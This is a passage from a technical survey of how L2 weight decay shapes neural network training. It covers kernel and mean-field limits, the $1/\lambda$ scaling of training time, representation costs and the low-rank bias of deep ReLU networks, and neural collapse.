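where $K(X,X)$ is the $n\times n$ matrix of kernel values on the training inputs and $K(x,X)$ is the row of kernel values between $x$ and those inputs. This is kernel ridge regression. Along an eigenvector of the matrix with eigenvalue $\gamma$, the fit keeps a fraction $\gamma/(\gamma+\lambda)$ of the target, just as ridge regression does along a singular direction.

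Hu, Li and Yu also bound the error on clean test data after training on noisy labels. Suppose that the noise has mean zero and size $\sigma$, and that the test loss lies between 0 and 1 and changes no faster than the prediction. With high probability the expected loss is at most

$$\frac{\sqrt\lambda+O(1)}{2}\sqrt{\frac{y^\top K(X,X)^{-1}y}{n}}+O\!\left(\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt\lambda}\right)$$

plus terms that vanish as $n$ grows. Here $y$ contains the clean labels, which the algorithm never sees. A stronger penalty increases the first term and decreases the second. For certain smooth functions, $y^\top K(X,X)^{-1}y$ stays bounded as $n$ grows. Balancing the two terms then gives a $\lambda$ of order $\sigma\sqrt n$ and a loss of order $\sqrt\sigma\,n^{-1/4}$.

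In their experiments on mislabelled images of the digits 5 and 8, the penalty gave a much lower test error than unpenalised training and about the same error as early stopping. It also helped an 11-layer convolutional network tell aeroplanes from cars when 20% of the labels were wrong. The weights moved little in both cases, as the theory assumes.

The theorem covers the linearised model, and Hu, Li and Yu assumed that a wide network stays close to it. Proofs for unpenalised training did not settle this, because they relied on the training error falling to zero, which a penalty prevents. Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Noise and Initialization in Wide Neural Networks*, supply the missing proof. The Hessian of the penalised loss is

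$$J^\top J+\sum_{i=1}^n\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)\nabla^2_\theta f(x_i)+\lambda I,$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian. The first term never has negative curvature. The second can, but near the initial weights its size is only of order $1/\sqrt m$, so in a wide enough network the curvature is at least about $\lambda$ in every direction. This is the strong convexity of ridge regression, restricted to a ball around $\theta_0$ that training does not leave.

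Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues conclude that the gradient shrinks exponentially, and that with high probability the network's output stays within order $1/\sqrt m$ of the linearised model's output throughout training. The kernel matrix need not be invertible, just as $X^\top X$ need not be in ridge regression. Their proof requires the activation function to have a Lipschitz derivative, which rules out the ReLU.

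A wide network trained with this penalty therefore has all five of ridge regression's guarantees, at least within that ball. But it can learn only functions that its fixed features can represent, and few people train networks this way.

### The ordinary penalty shrinks the kernel

The usual L2 penalty pulls the weights towards zero, which changes the features. In a network that is homogeneous of degree $k$, multiplying all the weights by $c$ multiplies the gradient of the output by $c^{k-1}$ and the kernel by $c^{2(k-1)}$. Under gradient flow, the penalty multiplies the weights by $e^{-\lambda t}$. At infinite width, fitting the data changes each weight too little to offset this shrinkage.

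Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari (2020), in *On the training dynamics of deep networks with L2 regularization*, turn this into a theorem. With errors summed over the training set, the kernel at time $t$ is $e^{-2(k-1)\lambda t}K$, and the output follows

$$\frac{df_t(x)}{dt}=-e^{-2(k-1)\lambda t}\sum_{i=1}^nK(x,x_i)\,\frac{\partial\ell_i}{\partial f_t(x_i)}-k\lambda f_t(x),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$. The first term comes from the data and the second from the penalty. In a linear model $k=1$, so the first term keeps its full strength and the two settle into balance at the ridge solution. For $k\ge2$ the first term fades away. With squared loss, Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari prove that the outputs on the training set then tend to zero.

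The theorem assumes a conjecture by Dyer and Gur-Ari about how certain averages of the network's derivatives scale with width. The conjecture has been proved for polynomial activations, but for the ReLU the evidence is numerical.

In the example with weights $a_r$ and $b_r$, the degree is 2 and one can derive the equations directly. Writing $K$ for the kernel's single value,

$$\frac{df}{dt}=K(1-f)-2\lambda f,\qquad \frac{dK}{dt}=-2\lambda K+\frac4m f(1-f).$$

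The last term vanishes at infinite width. With $\lambda=0.01$ and an initial output of zero, the output rises to 0.99 by time 5 and is still 0.94 at time $1/\lambda=100$. It then falls to 0.5 by time 255 and 0.02 by time 500. A linear model with the same initial kernel would converge to $2/2.01\approx0.995$.

On real data the kernel matrix has eigenvalues of very different sizes. The network fits a direction with eigenvalue $\gamma$ after a time of about $1/\gamma$, if this is before the decay at around $1/\lambda$. It never fits directions with $\gamma$ well below $\lambda$. Up to a time of order $1/\lambda$, training therefore looks much like ridge regression, and stopping when the loss is lowest gives a regularised model.

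At finite width the output need not decay to zero. In the example, the smallest penalty for producing an output $f$ is $\lambda\sqrt m\,|f|$, by the balancing argument used for two scalars. The output at the global minimum is then $f=1-\lambda\sqrt m$, or zero if $\lambda\ge1/\sqrt m$. With 10,000 neurons, it is 0.9 at $\lambda=0.001$ and zero at $\lambda=0.01$. Any fixed $\lambda>0$ exceeds $1/\sqrt m$ once the network is wide enough, so the output at the global minimum is then zero, which matches the theorem's limit.

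The $\sqrt m$ in this formula comes from the factor $1/\sqrt m$ in the network. The more common standard parameterisation omits this factor and uses smaller initial weights instead. The minimum penalty is then $\lambda|f|$ at every width, and the nonzero solution still exists for any $\lambda<1$. In an appendix, Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari extend this analysis to deeper linear networks. With the scaling used in their theorem, a nonzero solution requires $\lambda$ to shrink like $m^{-1/2}$ for two weight matrices and like $m^{-2/3}$ for three.

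They also trained a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units on 200 handwritten digits. The infinite-width equation predicted the training loss well until after the loss reached its minimum. The predicted loss then kept rising as the predicted function decayed to zero, but the real network's function did not decay to zero.

### Time to best accuracy

In their main experiments, Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari measured how long a network takes to come within 0.5% of its best test accuracy. They trained a fully connected network with three hidden layers on 512 handwritten digits, and convolutional networks and a Wide ResNet (a convolutional network with skip connections and many channels per layer) on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. In each case the time was roughly proportional to $1/\lambda$. With plain stochastic gradient descent, it was roughly proportional to $1/(\eta\lambda)$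 over six orders of magnitude of $\eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The constant of proportionality varied by up to about a factor of ten within one architecture.

The best way to tune $\lambda$ therefore depends on how training time is set. If the number of epochs is fixed, one value of $\lambda$ is best, because a weaker penalty does not have time to act. If training time grows like $1/\lambda$, accuracy improves as $\lambda$ falls and then levels off. A small positive $\lambda$ often did better than no penalty, even when the unpenalised network trained for longer. Small values of $\lambda$ can require much more training, and the longest Wide ResNet runs took 5,000 epochs, compared with the usual 300 or so.

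The rule can be used to estimate a good $\lambda$ from a short training run. Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari trained a Wide ResNet for two epochs at $\lambda=0.01$ and found that accuracy peaked when the number of epochs times $\lambda$ reached 0.0066. They then set $\lambda=0.0066/T$ for a budget of $T$ epochs, which gave accuracy within 0.4 percentage points of that achieved with a tuned $\lambda$. For schedules that lower the step size during training, they replaced $T$ with the time of the first reduction. For one 200-epoch schedule, this gave $\lambda\approx0.0001$ and 96.0% accuracy, compared with 96.7% for the tuned value of 0.0005.

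They also tried starting with a strong penalty and dividing it by ten whenever the training loss or error rose. This trained faster and reached a higher accuracy than a tuned constant penalty when the step size was constant, but it did worse when the step size followed a schedule.

The $1/\lambda$ rule failed for a narrow network with 64 units per layer on CIFAR-10. When $\lambda$ was below its best value, the time to peak accuracy stopped growing, and the accuracy was lower. In a ResNet-50 on the much larger ImageNet data set, longer training did not make up for a small $\lambda$ either. Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari attribute both failures to the networks not being overparameterised enough.

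It is less certain that kernel decay explains the rule in the cases where the rule holds. Ridge regression also takes time of order $1/\lambda$ to converge when the data leave the loss flat in some directions, and a wide network has many nearly flat directions. Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari consider flat directions an insufficient explanation because accuracy in some runs peaked and then fell, which fits kernel decay better. But both effects produce the $1/\lambda$ scaling, so both could contribute.

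### Training only the hidden layer

A theorem from 2021 seems to contradict the decay to zero. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Regularization Matters*, prove that the ordinary L2 penalty makes a wide ReLU network learn as well as kernel ridge regression. Their network is

$$f(x)=\frac1{\sqrt m}\sum_{r=1}^m a_r\max(0,w_r\cdot x),$$

with inputs spread uniformly over the unit sphere in $d$ dimensions and noise in the targets. Without a penalty, the squared distance between the network and the true function stays above a positive constant, however large $n$ is, if training is too short or too long. With a penalty of order $n^{(d-1)/(2d-1)}$ on summed errors, the squared distance is at most of order

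$$n^{-d/(2d-1)}.$$

No method can achieve a better rate over all functions with a bounded norm in the kernel's function space. In ten dimensions, halving this error takes about 3.7 times as many examples.

Hu, Wang and colleagues' setting differs from Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari's in three ways, and the decisive one is that they fix every $a_r$ at $1$ or $-1$ and train only the hidden weights $w_r$. The output is then homogeneous of degree $k=1$ in the trained weights, so the decay factor $e^{-2(k-1)\lambda t}$ equals 1. This also follows from the gradient with respect to $w_r$, which is $a_rx/\sqrt m$ when the neuron is active and zero otherwise. Shrinking $w_r$ without rotating it doesn't change when the neuron is active, so the features and the kernel stay the same.

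The strength of the penalty also differs. Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari hold $\lambda$ and the data fixed as the width grows, whereas Hu, Wang and colleagues raise $\lambda$ with $n$. But the kernel matrix also grows with $n$, and its eigenvalues sum to $n/2$, so the penalty becomes weaker relative to the data, as it should in ridge regression, which needs less shrinkage per example when there are more data.

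Training time does not explain the difference. The result of Hu, Wang and colleagues requires about $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps, up to logarithmic factors, for the random initial weights to shrink enough, and the kernel of a network with both layers trained decays on the same timescale. By the time the penalty has shrunk the initial weights by a factor of 100, the kernel of an infinitely wide two-layer network has shrunk by a factor of 10,000 if both layers are trained, but has not shrunk if only the hidden layer is trained.

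The theorem also holds only up to a certain training time. The part of each $w_r$ that comes from initialisation shrinks exponentially, while the part learned from the data does not. When the two become comparable, the neurons can rotate and their activation patterns can change, so the proof no longer applies. Hu, Wang and colleagues conjecture that the result holds for unlimited training. In an experiment on the digits 5 and 8 with noisy labels, the test error of a penalised network with two hidden layers of 500 neurons stayed flat for 50,000 iterations, while the unpenalised network's test error rose after about 10,000.

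The rate is optimal only for functions with a finite norm under this kernel. Wang and Lin's result for wide ReLU networks covers a different class of functions, on which ridge regression with fixed random features can do far worse than a fully trained network.

### A network as a distribution over neurons

The second limit keeps feature learning. The network now outputs the average of its neurons,

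$$f(x)=\frac1m\sum_{r=1}^m h(x;\theta_r),$$

where $\theta_r$ contains all the weights of neuron $r$. Because each neuron's contribution is divided by $m$ and not $\sqrt m$, the neurons have to move by an amount that does not shrink with width. As $m$ grows, the list of neurons becomes a probability distribution $q$ over possible neurons, and the output becomes the mean of $h(x;\theta)$ under $q$. Physicists call such a description a mean-field limit.

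The network's output is linear in $q$, the distribution of its neurons' weights $\theta$, so any loss that is convex in the output is also convex in $q$. The L2 penalty is $\lambda$ times the average of $\|\theta\|^2$, which is also linear in $q$. Averaging two distributions is different from averaging the weights themselves. For example, if a neuron with weights $\theta=(a,b)$ computes $h=ab$, a network whose neurons all equal $(1,1)$ outputs 1, and so does one whose neurons all equal $(-1,-1)$. Averaging their weights gives $(0,0)$ and an output of 0, while averaging their distributions gives a network with half its neurons of each kind, which still outputs 1.

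For two-layer ReLU networks, this is the ordinary penalised problem with rescaled weights. Dividing every weight by $\sqrt m$ turns the average of neurons into a sum, and the average of $\|\theta_r\|^2$ into the usual sum of squared weights. This setting differs from the kernel regime in the size of the initial weights.

Convexity in $q$ does not by itself guarantee that gradient descent reaches a global minimum, because gradient descent moves existing neurons continuously and cannot create one where it is needed. Chizat and Bach proved in 2018 that, under structural assumptions, the infinite-width gradient flow reaches a global minimum if it converges, but they gave no convergence rate. Later papers obtain rates by adding noise.

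### How noise gives a rate

Wei, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Regularization Matters*, a different paper with the same main title, continually replace a tiny fraction of the neurons with random new ones. If the current distribution is not optimal, convexity guarantees that either ordinary gradient steps or adding neurons in some direction would lower the loss substantially. In the second case, the random replacements have already put a few neurons near that direction, and these grow exponentially because the gradient for a neuron in a network of degree 2 is proportional to the neuron's size. The loss comes within $\varepsilon$ of its global minimum in a time of order $d^2/\varepsilon^4$, times a polynomial in $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, the number of examples and the initial excess loss.

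The time is polynomial only for an infinitely wide network. The fraction of neurons replaced per unit of time is $\varepsilon^d$ or less, up to a power that grows with the size of the problem. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $d=10$, even $\varepsilon^d$ is $10^{-20}$, so a finite network would need about $10^{20}$ neurons to replace one per unit of time. The result therefore does not conflict with the exponential widths that Boursier and colleagues found necessary on orthogonal data. The theorem also assumes that the neurons are differentiable, which ReLU neurons are not.

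Mean-field Langevin dynamics adds Gaussian noise to every gradient step instead. Let $\tau$ be the strength of the noise and $F(q)$ the loss plus the L2 penalty. The noisy flow then minimises

$$\mathcal L(q)=F(q)+\tau\int q\log q ,$$

where the second term is lower for more spread-out distributions. It is strictly convex, so there is at most one optimal distribution.

The L2 penalty is essential here. The optimal distribution $q_*$ is proportional to $e^{-g(\theta)/\tau}$, where $g(\theta)$ is the rate at which $F$ changes when one adds neurons with weights $\theta$. The penalty adds $\lambda\|\theta\|^2$ to $g$, which gives the distribution Gaussian tails. Without the penalty, if the neurons' outputs are bounded, $e^{-g/\tau}$ does not shrink at infinity and the noise scatters the neurons without limit.

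Nitanda, Wu and Suzuki (2022), in *Convex Analysis of the Mean Field Langevin Dynamics*, prove convergence by comparing the current distribution $q$ with $p_q$, the distribution proportional to $e^{-g/\tau}$ when $g$ is computed at $q$. They show that

$$\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_q)\ \ge\ \mathcal L(q)-\mathcal L(q_*)\ \ge\ \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_*),$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The left-hand inequality bounds the remaining gap by a quantity that depends only on the current network. That makes it possible to check how close training is to the optimum, whereas for the noiseless problem even confirming optimality can be NP-hard.

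The rate depends on a log-Sobolev inequality. This says that the divergence $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p_q)$ is at most $1/(2\alpha)$ times the mean squared length of $\nabla\log(q/p_q)$, for some constant $\alpha>0$. The flow lowers $\mathcal L$ at a rate of $\tau^2$ times that same mean squared length. Combining this with the bound on the gap gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\mathcal L(q_t)\le-2\alpha\tau\,\big(\mathcal L(q_t)-\mathcal L(q_*)\big),$$

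and so the gap shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-2\alpha\tau t}$. The inequality plays the same role as the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition for ordinary gradient descent.

For bounded, smooth neurons, Nitanda and colleagues obtain $\alpha=\frac{2\lambda}{\tau}e^{-O(1/\tau)}$. The guaranteed rate is therefore

$$4\lambda\,e^{-O(1/\tau)}.$$

Without the exponential factor, this is the rate that strong convexity guarantees for a linear model with the penalty $\lambda\|w\|^2$. As in ridge regression, the rate is proportional to $\lambda$ and the guarantee holds for any positive $\lambda$, whereas several earlier results needed a strong penalty.

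The exponential factor comes from nonconvexity in the individual neurons. If the constant in the exponent were 1, the factor would be 0.37 at $\tau=1$, about $5\times10^{-5}$ at $\tau=0.1$ and about $4\times10^{-44}$ at $\tau=0.01$. More noise gives faster guaranteed convergence but moves the optimum further from that of the penalised loss. Nitanda and colleagues plot a one-dimensional example with $\tau=\lambda=0.01$ in which the neurons settle into the optimal distribution, so the bound can be very pessimistic.

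Chizat (2022), in *Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics*, independently proved exponential convergence with the same pair of inequalities. He also proved that the dynamics converge when the noise is gradually reduced to zero, which removes the bias it causes. The noise has to be reduced slowly because the guaranteed convergence rate drops sharply as $\tau$ shrinks.

Nitanda and colleagues also cover discrete steps, but both papers assume infinitely many neurons. For finite networks, propagation of chaos theorems bound how far $m$ interacting neurons can be from the limiting distribution. *Mirror Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (2025) cites several such theorems, including one whose bound is uniform over training time.

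### A task that the kernel learns slowly

Wei and colleagues also show how much using a fixed kernel can hurt performance. Their inputs have $d$ coordinates, but only the first two determine the label. These two are $(1,0)$ or $(-1,0)$ when the label is $+1$, and $(0,1)$ or $(0,-1)$ when it is $-1$, with all four cases equally likely. Every other coordinate is a random $1$ or $-1$.

Four ReLU neurons solve the task, since the label equals $|x_1|-|x_2|$ and each absolute value takes two neurons. No linear classifier can solve it, because flipping the signs of $x_1$ and $x_2$ leaves the label unchanged. On these data the label also equals $x_1^2-x_2^2$, but a kernel method that treats all coordinates alike has to learn that combination from among the $d(d+1)/2$ possible products of two coordinates.

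Wei and colleagues prove that, with up to about $d^2$ examples, every predictor of the form $\sum_i\beta_iK(x_i,x)$ has a test error above a fixed constant, with high probability. This includes kernel ridge regression at any $\lambda$, so a penalty centred on the initial weights does not help. The network that globally minimises the logistic loss with a weak ordinary L2 penalty has a test error of at most order $\sqrt{d/n}$ with $n$ examples, so a number of examples proportional to $d$ is enough to bring it below that constant.

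The upper bound comes from the normalised margin, which is the smallest value of $y_if(x_i)$ over the training set after the weights are rescaled so that their squares sum to 1. Wei and colleagues prove that for any homogeneous network, of any depth, that can separate the data, the global minimiser's normalised margin approaches the largest possible one as $\lambda\to0$. The logistic loss decreases as outputs of the right sign grow, and the penalty increases with the norm, so the best network has the most output per unit of norm.

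In the example, the four-neuron network has a normalised margin of $1/8$ for every $d$. A standard bound says that the test error is at most of order $C/(\gamma\sqrt n)$, where $\gamma$ is the margin and $C$ is the largest input norm, here $\sqrt{d-1}$. The test error is therefore at most of order $\sqrt{d/n}$. Adding neurons can never lower the largest possible margin, so the bound does not get worse with width.

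The comparison concerns global minimisers, which Wei and colleagues' noisy flow can reach in polynomial time at infinite width. They also tested plain gradient descent on 200 examples with 20 coordinates each, labelled by a network with ten hidden neurons. The initial weights were large, so the unpenalised network fitted the data within 50 steps and few of its activation patterns changed. With $\lambda=5\times10^{-4}$, the weights moved further from the same initial values, and the network ended with a larger margin and higher test accuracy.

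## Deep ReLU networks and what the penalty prefers

In a two-layer ReLU network, an L2 penalty on the weights acts as a convex penalty on the function the network computes, but this is not true with three or more layers. Its effect in those networks can still be described, and it gets closer to a penalty on rank as depth increases. However, most of the theorems are about the global minimum, which gradient descent often does not reach.

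### From a penalty on weights to a penalty on functions

Ongie and Parhi (2026), in *Representation Costs in Data Science*, study the representation cost, the smallest sum of squared weights that realises a function, for ReLU networks with $L$ layers and hidden layers of any width. They divide by the number of layers and leave the biases unpenalised:

$$R_L(f)=\min_{\text{networks computing }f}\ \frac1L\sum_{l=1}^L\|W_l\|^2 .$$

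The training loss depends only on the function the network computes, so one can first find the weights with the smallest L2 norm for each function and then minimise over functions. Penalised training therefore has the same minimum value as minimising the training loss plus $\frac{\lambda L}{2}R_L(f)$ over functions $f$.

Nobody has a general formula for $R_L$ when $L\ge3$, but two properties are easy to derive. Multiplying every weight matrix by $c^{1/L}$ and adjusting the biases multiplies the function by $c>0$, so $R_L(cf)=c^{2/L}R_L(f)$. Running the networks for $f$ and $g$ side by side and summing their outputs in the last layer gives $f+g$, so $R_L(f+g)\le R_L(f)+R_L(g)$. At $L=2$, $R_L$ scales in proportion to $c$, and the two properties together make it convex. At $L=3$, halving a function only reduces $R_L$ to 63% of its value. If $R_3$ were convex, it would fall to 50% or less, because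 it is zero for the zero function, so $R_3$ is not convex.

Raising $R_L$ to the power $L/2$ restores proportional scaling but does not always restore convexity. Ongie and Parhi prove that $R_L^{L/2}$ is a quasi-seminorm, which means that the triangle inequality holds only up to a constant factor. They also prove that for $L>2$ the set of functions with $R_L \le 1$ is not convex, provided that the network has at least two inputs and two outputs and that the input domain has a nonempty interior.

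Their counterexample uses two functions. One passes the first input coordinate through a ReLU to the first output, and the other does the same with the second coordinate and the second output. Each needs a single weight of 1 per layer, so each costs 1. Where both ReLUs are active, the average of the two functions has a Jacobian (the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs) with two singular values of $1/2$. Ongie and Parhi show that the product of the two largest singular values is at most $(R_L/2)^L$. Hence $1/4\le(R_L/2)^L$, and the average costs at least

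$$2^{1-2/L}.$$

This is also an upper bound, by the scaling and addition rules. The average costs 1.26 with three layers and 1.74 with ten.

The argument that all optimal two-layer networks make the same predictions on the training data therefore does not extend to deeper networks, because it requires that averaging never raise the penalty. Working with functions instead of weights removes the symmetries between equivalent networks but does not make the problem convex. Ongie and Parhi leave open whether some norm is always within a constant factor of $R_L^{L/2}$.

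A minimiser still exists, at least for losses that grow without limit as the predictions do, such as the squared loss. The unpenalised biases could also grow without limit, which complicates the proof, but Ongie and Parhi show that they can be shifted back without changing the predictions on the training data. They also prove that, for $n$ examples, making the hidden layers wider than $n^2$ neurons (10,000 for 100 examples) cannot lower the minimum. Their proof treats the choice of neurons in each layer as a group lasso problem, which has a solution with at most $n^2$ of them.

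The cost $R_L$ also bounds the function's Lipschitz constant by $R_L^{L/2}$. But bad stationary points remain, because setting all weights to zero and the final bias to the best constant prediction gives a local minimum for every $\lambda>0$, for the same reason as in deep linear networks with three or more layers.

An extra layer can greatly reduce the L2 penalty needed to represent some functions. The pyramid $\max(0,1-|x_1|-|x_2|)$ requires an infinite penalty with two layers, even with infinitely many neurons, but a finite one with three. Ongie and Parhi prove that every function with a finite penalty at one depth also has a finite penalty at the next. It is unknown whether each further layer makes the penalty finite for new functions.

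### Convex forms beyond two layers

The convex problem for two-layer networks is to choose how much of each type of neuron to include in a sum. A standard deeper network is not such a sum, because its later neurons all share the same earlier layers. Adding the outputs of many small parallel subnetworks does give a sum, but the ordinary L2 penalty on an amount $c$ of a subnetwork grows as $c^{2/L}$, which is not convex in $c$.

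In 2021, Ergen and Pilanci found an exact convex form of the training problem for parallel three-layer networks. They apply the L2 penalty only to the last two layers of each subnetwork and cap the norm of the first layer's weights. The penalty is then proportional to $c$, as it is for a neuron in a two-layer network, and training becomes a group lasso. Its variables correspond to combinations of activation patterns in both hidden layers, so the problem is even larger than the two-layer one.

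In the same year, Wang, Ergen and Pilanci extended the approach to deeper parallel networks by replacing the squared norms of the layers with the $L$-th powers of those norms, which also makes the penalty proportional to $c$. They proved that for standard linear networks with three or more layers and several outputs, the optimal value of the convex dual problem can be strictly below that of the training problem. The exact convex forms therefore need both a parallel architecture and a modified penalty, so they do not apply to an ordinary three-layer network with an ordinary L2 penalty.

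### At large depth the cost becomes a rank

In a deep linear network, the cost per layer approaches the rank of the matrix as the number of layers grows. In *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks*, Jacot (2022) looks for the corresponding quantity in ReLU networks, using two definitions of rank. The Jacobian rank of a function is the largest rank of its Jacobian at any input. The bottleneck rank is the smallest $k$ for which the function is a piecewise linear map into $k$ dimensions followed by a piecewise linear map out of them.

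The Jacobian rank and the bottleneck rank can differ. For example, a piecewise linear map can squash a ring-shaped region onto a closed loop inside it while leaving every point of the loop in place. Its Jacobian rank is 1 because the image is a curve, but its bottleneck rank is 2 because a closed loop cannot fit into a line without overlapping itself.

Jacot proves that the limiting cost per layer lies between the two:

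$$\text{Jacobian rank}\ \le\ \lim_{L\to\infty}R_L(f)\ \le\ \text{bottleneck rank}.$$

The upper bound comes from constructing a network whose first few layers map the input into $k$ dimensions, whose last few map those $k$ dimensions to the output, and whose layers in between copy $k$ positive numbers. Each copying layer has $k$ weights equal to 1, so it adds $k$ to the sum of squared weights, and in a very deep network these layers account for most of the total. Jacot conjectures that the limit always equals the bottleneck rank. The proof covers functions that are linear up to invertible piecewise linear maps of the inputs and outputs, for which the two ranks are equal.

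A preference for low rank can lead a nonlinear network to learn a function whose rank is too low. A matrix of too low a rank generally cannot fit the data, but a function of bottleneck rank 1 can fit any finite training set. It projects the inputs onto a line where no two coincide, then maps the line to a curve through all the targets. Jacot proves that the global minimum in a sufficiently deep network therefore has approximately rank 1, even if the true function has a higher rank.

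### Low dimension against regularity

To see what happens at realistic depths, Jacot (2023), in *Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features*, expands the total cost, which is $L$ times the cost per layer:

$$L\,R_L(f)=L\,R^{(0)}(f)+R^{(1)}(f)+\frac1L R^{(2)}(f)+O(L^{-2}).$$

The leading coefficient $R^{(0)}$ is the limiting rank. In the linear case, $R^{(1)}$ is twice the logarithm of the product of the nonzero singular values. For a ten-layer linear network representing a matrix whose only nonzero singular value is 2, the three terms are 10, 1.386 and 0.096. They sum to 11.48, and the exact cost is 11.49.

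For nonlinear functions, $R^{(1)}$ measures irregularity. $R^{(1)}$ is at least twice the logarithm of the product of the Jacobian's nonzero singular values at any input where the Jacobian has rank $R^{(0)}$, so a function that stretches its inputs strongly in several directions has a high $R^{(1)}$. When two functions and their composition all have the same $R^{(0)}$, the $R^{(1)}$ of the composition is at most the sum of the two functions' $R^{(1)}$ values. The penalty therefore balances low dimension against regularity, and each additional layer gives more weight to dimension.

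The trade-off explains how a network can recover the right rank at intermediate depth. If the true function has rank $k>1$, its total penalty is about $kL+C$, where $C$ does not depend on the number of examples $n$. A rank-1 function that fits the data has a penalty of about $L+C_n$, and $C_n$ grows with $n$ because the line has to bend through an increasing number of scattered targets. Jacot gives a growth rate of $2(1-1/k)\log n$ for such data. The true function has the smaller penalty as long as $(k-1)L<C_n-C$. For $k=2$, having a thousand times as many examples extends this range of depths by only about seven layers.

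The results above compare the weight norms needed to represent different functions. Jacot also trained networks of different depths on synthetic data with a true rank of 2, using a penalty coefficient of 0.001. The rank of the middle weight matrix fell in steps as depth increased. Between steps, the squared norm of the weights grew linearly with depth, with a slope equal to the rank, as the expansion predicts. Beyond 25 layers, training failed and the weights shrank to zero.

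Training did not find the global minimum at every depth. Deep enough networks have rank-1 solutions that fit higher-rank data, but Jacot never saw training reach a fitting solution whose rank was too low. One possible reason is that such solutions have very high $R^{(1)}$, and another is that these minima may be very narrow. Solutions with too high a rank were common, but Jacot considers them less harmful because a higher-rank function can closely approximate a lower-rank one without becoming irregular.

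The expansion also implies that in almost every layer of a very deep minimum-norm network, $R^{(0)}$ singular values of the weight matrix are close to 1 and the rest are at most of order $1/\sqrt L$. The hidden representations can still diverge with depth, as Jacot shows with a counterexample whose norm is minimal. Gradient descent avoids this divergence if its step size is of order $1/L$, which is large for such a deep network. A step size this large prevents it from settling where the neural tangent kernel is too large, and the resulting bound on the kernel keeps the representations bounded in almost all layers.

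### Skip connections make copying free

The argument for low rank relies on the L2 penalty incurred by copying a representation from layer to layer. In a residual network, each block adds its output to its input through a skip connection, so a block with all weights at zero copies its input without incurring any penalty. *On the inductive bias of infinite-depth ResNets and the bottleneck rank* (Boix-Adsera, 2025) shows that a preference for low rank can still remain, because practical residual networks also have a matrix that embeds the input and another that produces the output.

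Boix-Adsera computes the cost exactly for linear residual networks. Let $r$ be the strength of the penalty on the blocks relative to that on the embedding and output matrices. With two weight matrices per block and infinitely many blocks, a singular value $s$ of the overall matrix costs

$$s\ \text{ if } s\le r,\qquad r\big(1+\log(s/r)\big)\ \text{ if } s>r,$$

and the cost of the matrix is the sum over its singular values. For large $r$ this is the nuclear norm, as in a two-layer linear network. For small $r$ it is roughly proportional to the rank. At $r=0.01$, a singular value of 1 costs 0.056 and a singular value of 2 costs 0.063, so size hardly matters and each new direction is expensive.

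The usual L2 penalty treats all layers alike, which corresponds to $r=1$. Two singular values of 1 then add 2 to the penalty, while a single one of 2 adds 1.69. So the penalty somewhat favours low rank, but only among singular values above 1. For nonlinear residual networks, Boix-Adsera concludes that the penalty favours low bottleneck rank when $r$ is small. These results describe minimum-norm weights, and Boix-Adsera notes that training might not find them.

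### Neural collapse

In classification, training often produces a particularly simple kind of low-rank structure. Papyan and colleagues described it in 2020 and called it neural collapse. It concerns the features, the outputs of the last hidden layer:

- All training examples of a class have nearly the same feature vector.
- The mean feature vectors of the classes form a symmetric arrangement, for example with equal lengths and right angles between them.
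- Each class's weight vector in the last layer points in the same direction as the class mean.

Much of the theory treats the features as free variables with their own L2 penalty, and ignores the inputs and the layers that produce the features. *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse* (Jacot, Súkeník and colleagues, 2024) instead analyses the training of a whole network, but requires it to end in at least two linear layers.

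The restriction allows them to use the balance between linear layers. The terms from the data cancel in the time derivative of

$$W_{l+1}^\top W_{l+1}-W_lW_l^\top,$$

just as they did in the equations for stationary points of deep linear networks. Under gradient flow, only the penalty acts on this difference, which shrinks like $e^{-2\lambda t}$. Once the last two layers are balanced, the features $Z$ have no component that the last matrix $W_L$ ignores. If the network also fits the labels, so that $W_LZ\approx Y$, then $Z$ must be close to $W_L^+Y$, where $W_L^+$ is the pseudo-inverse. All examples of a class have the same column in $Y$, and so they have nearly the same features.

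Jacot and colleagues prove that gradient descent with weight decay reaches this first part of neural collapse in two phases. In the first, the penalised loss falls at a geometric rate to a level proportional to $\lambda$, because the loss satisfies a shifted version of the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. This takes a time of order $\log(1/\lambda)$, where time is the number of steps multiplied by the step size. In the second, the linear layers become balanced over a time of order $1/\lambda$, up to a logarithmic factor. At $\lambda=0.001$, reducing the imbalance by a factor of 100 takes about 2,300 units of time.

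The theorem assumes a first layer at least as wide as the number of examples, later layers that are each no wider than the one before, and an initialisation with a small second layer and large weights elsewhere. The activation function must be smooth with a slope bounded away from zero, which excludes the ReLU but allows a smoothed leaky ReLU. Jacot and colleagues expect a similar result for ReLU networks.

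The other two parts of neural collapse require $W_L$ to have nearly equal singular values. Let $\kappa$ be the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value of the product of the $m$ linear layers. If these layers are balanced, the same ratio for $W_L$ is $\kappa^{1/m}$. For $\kappa=16$, this is 2 with four linear layers and 1.19 with sixteen.

Jacot and colleagues bound $\kappa$ at global minimisers, assuming that the nonlinear layers can fit the labels, but they do not prove that gradient descent reaches these minimisers. Their result for training is conditional, based on the observation that gradient descent with a large step size $\eta$ tends to settle where the largest curvature is about $2/\eta$. If it does, and the network nearly fits the data with bounded weights, then at least one partial product of the last linear layers has a bounded ratio.

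In their experiments on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, the class means became closer to orthogonal with more linear layers, as predicted. The variation within classes did not depend much on the number of linear layers.

### When a lower rank beats collapse

With $K$ classes and orthogonal class means, the features have rank $K$. If several layers collapse in this way, each must carry $K$ dimensions, and each dimension adds to the L2 penalty in every layer. Súkeník and colleagues showed in 2024 that collapse can therefore be suboptimal in the model with free features followed by several nonlinear layers. With more than two classes, lower-rank solutions without neural collapse can have a lower penalised loss.

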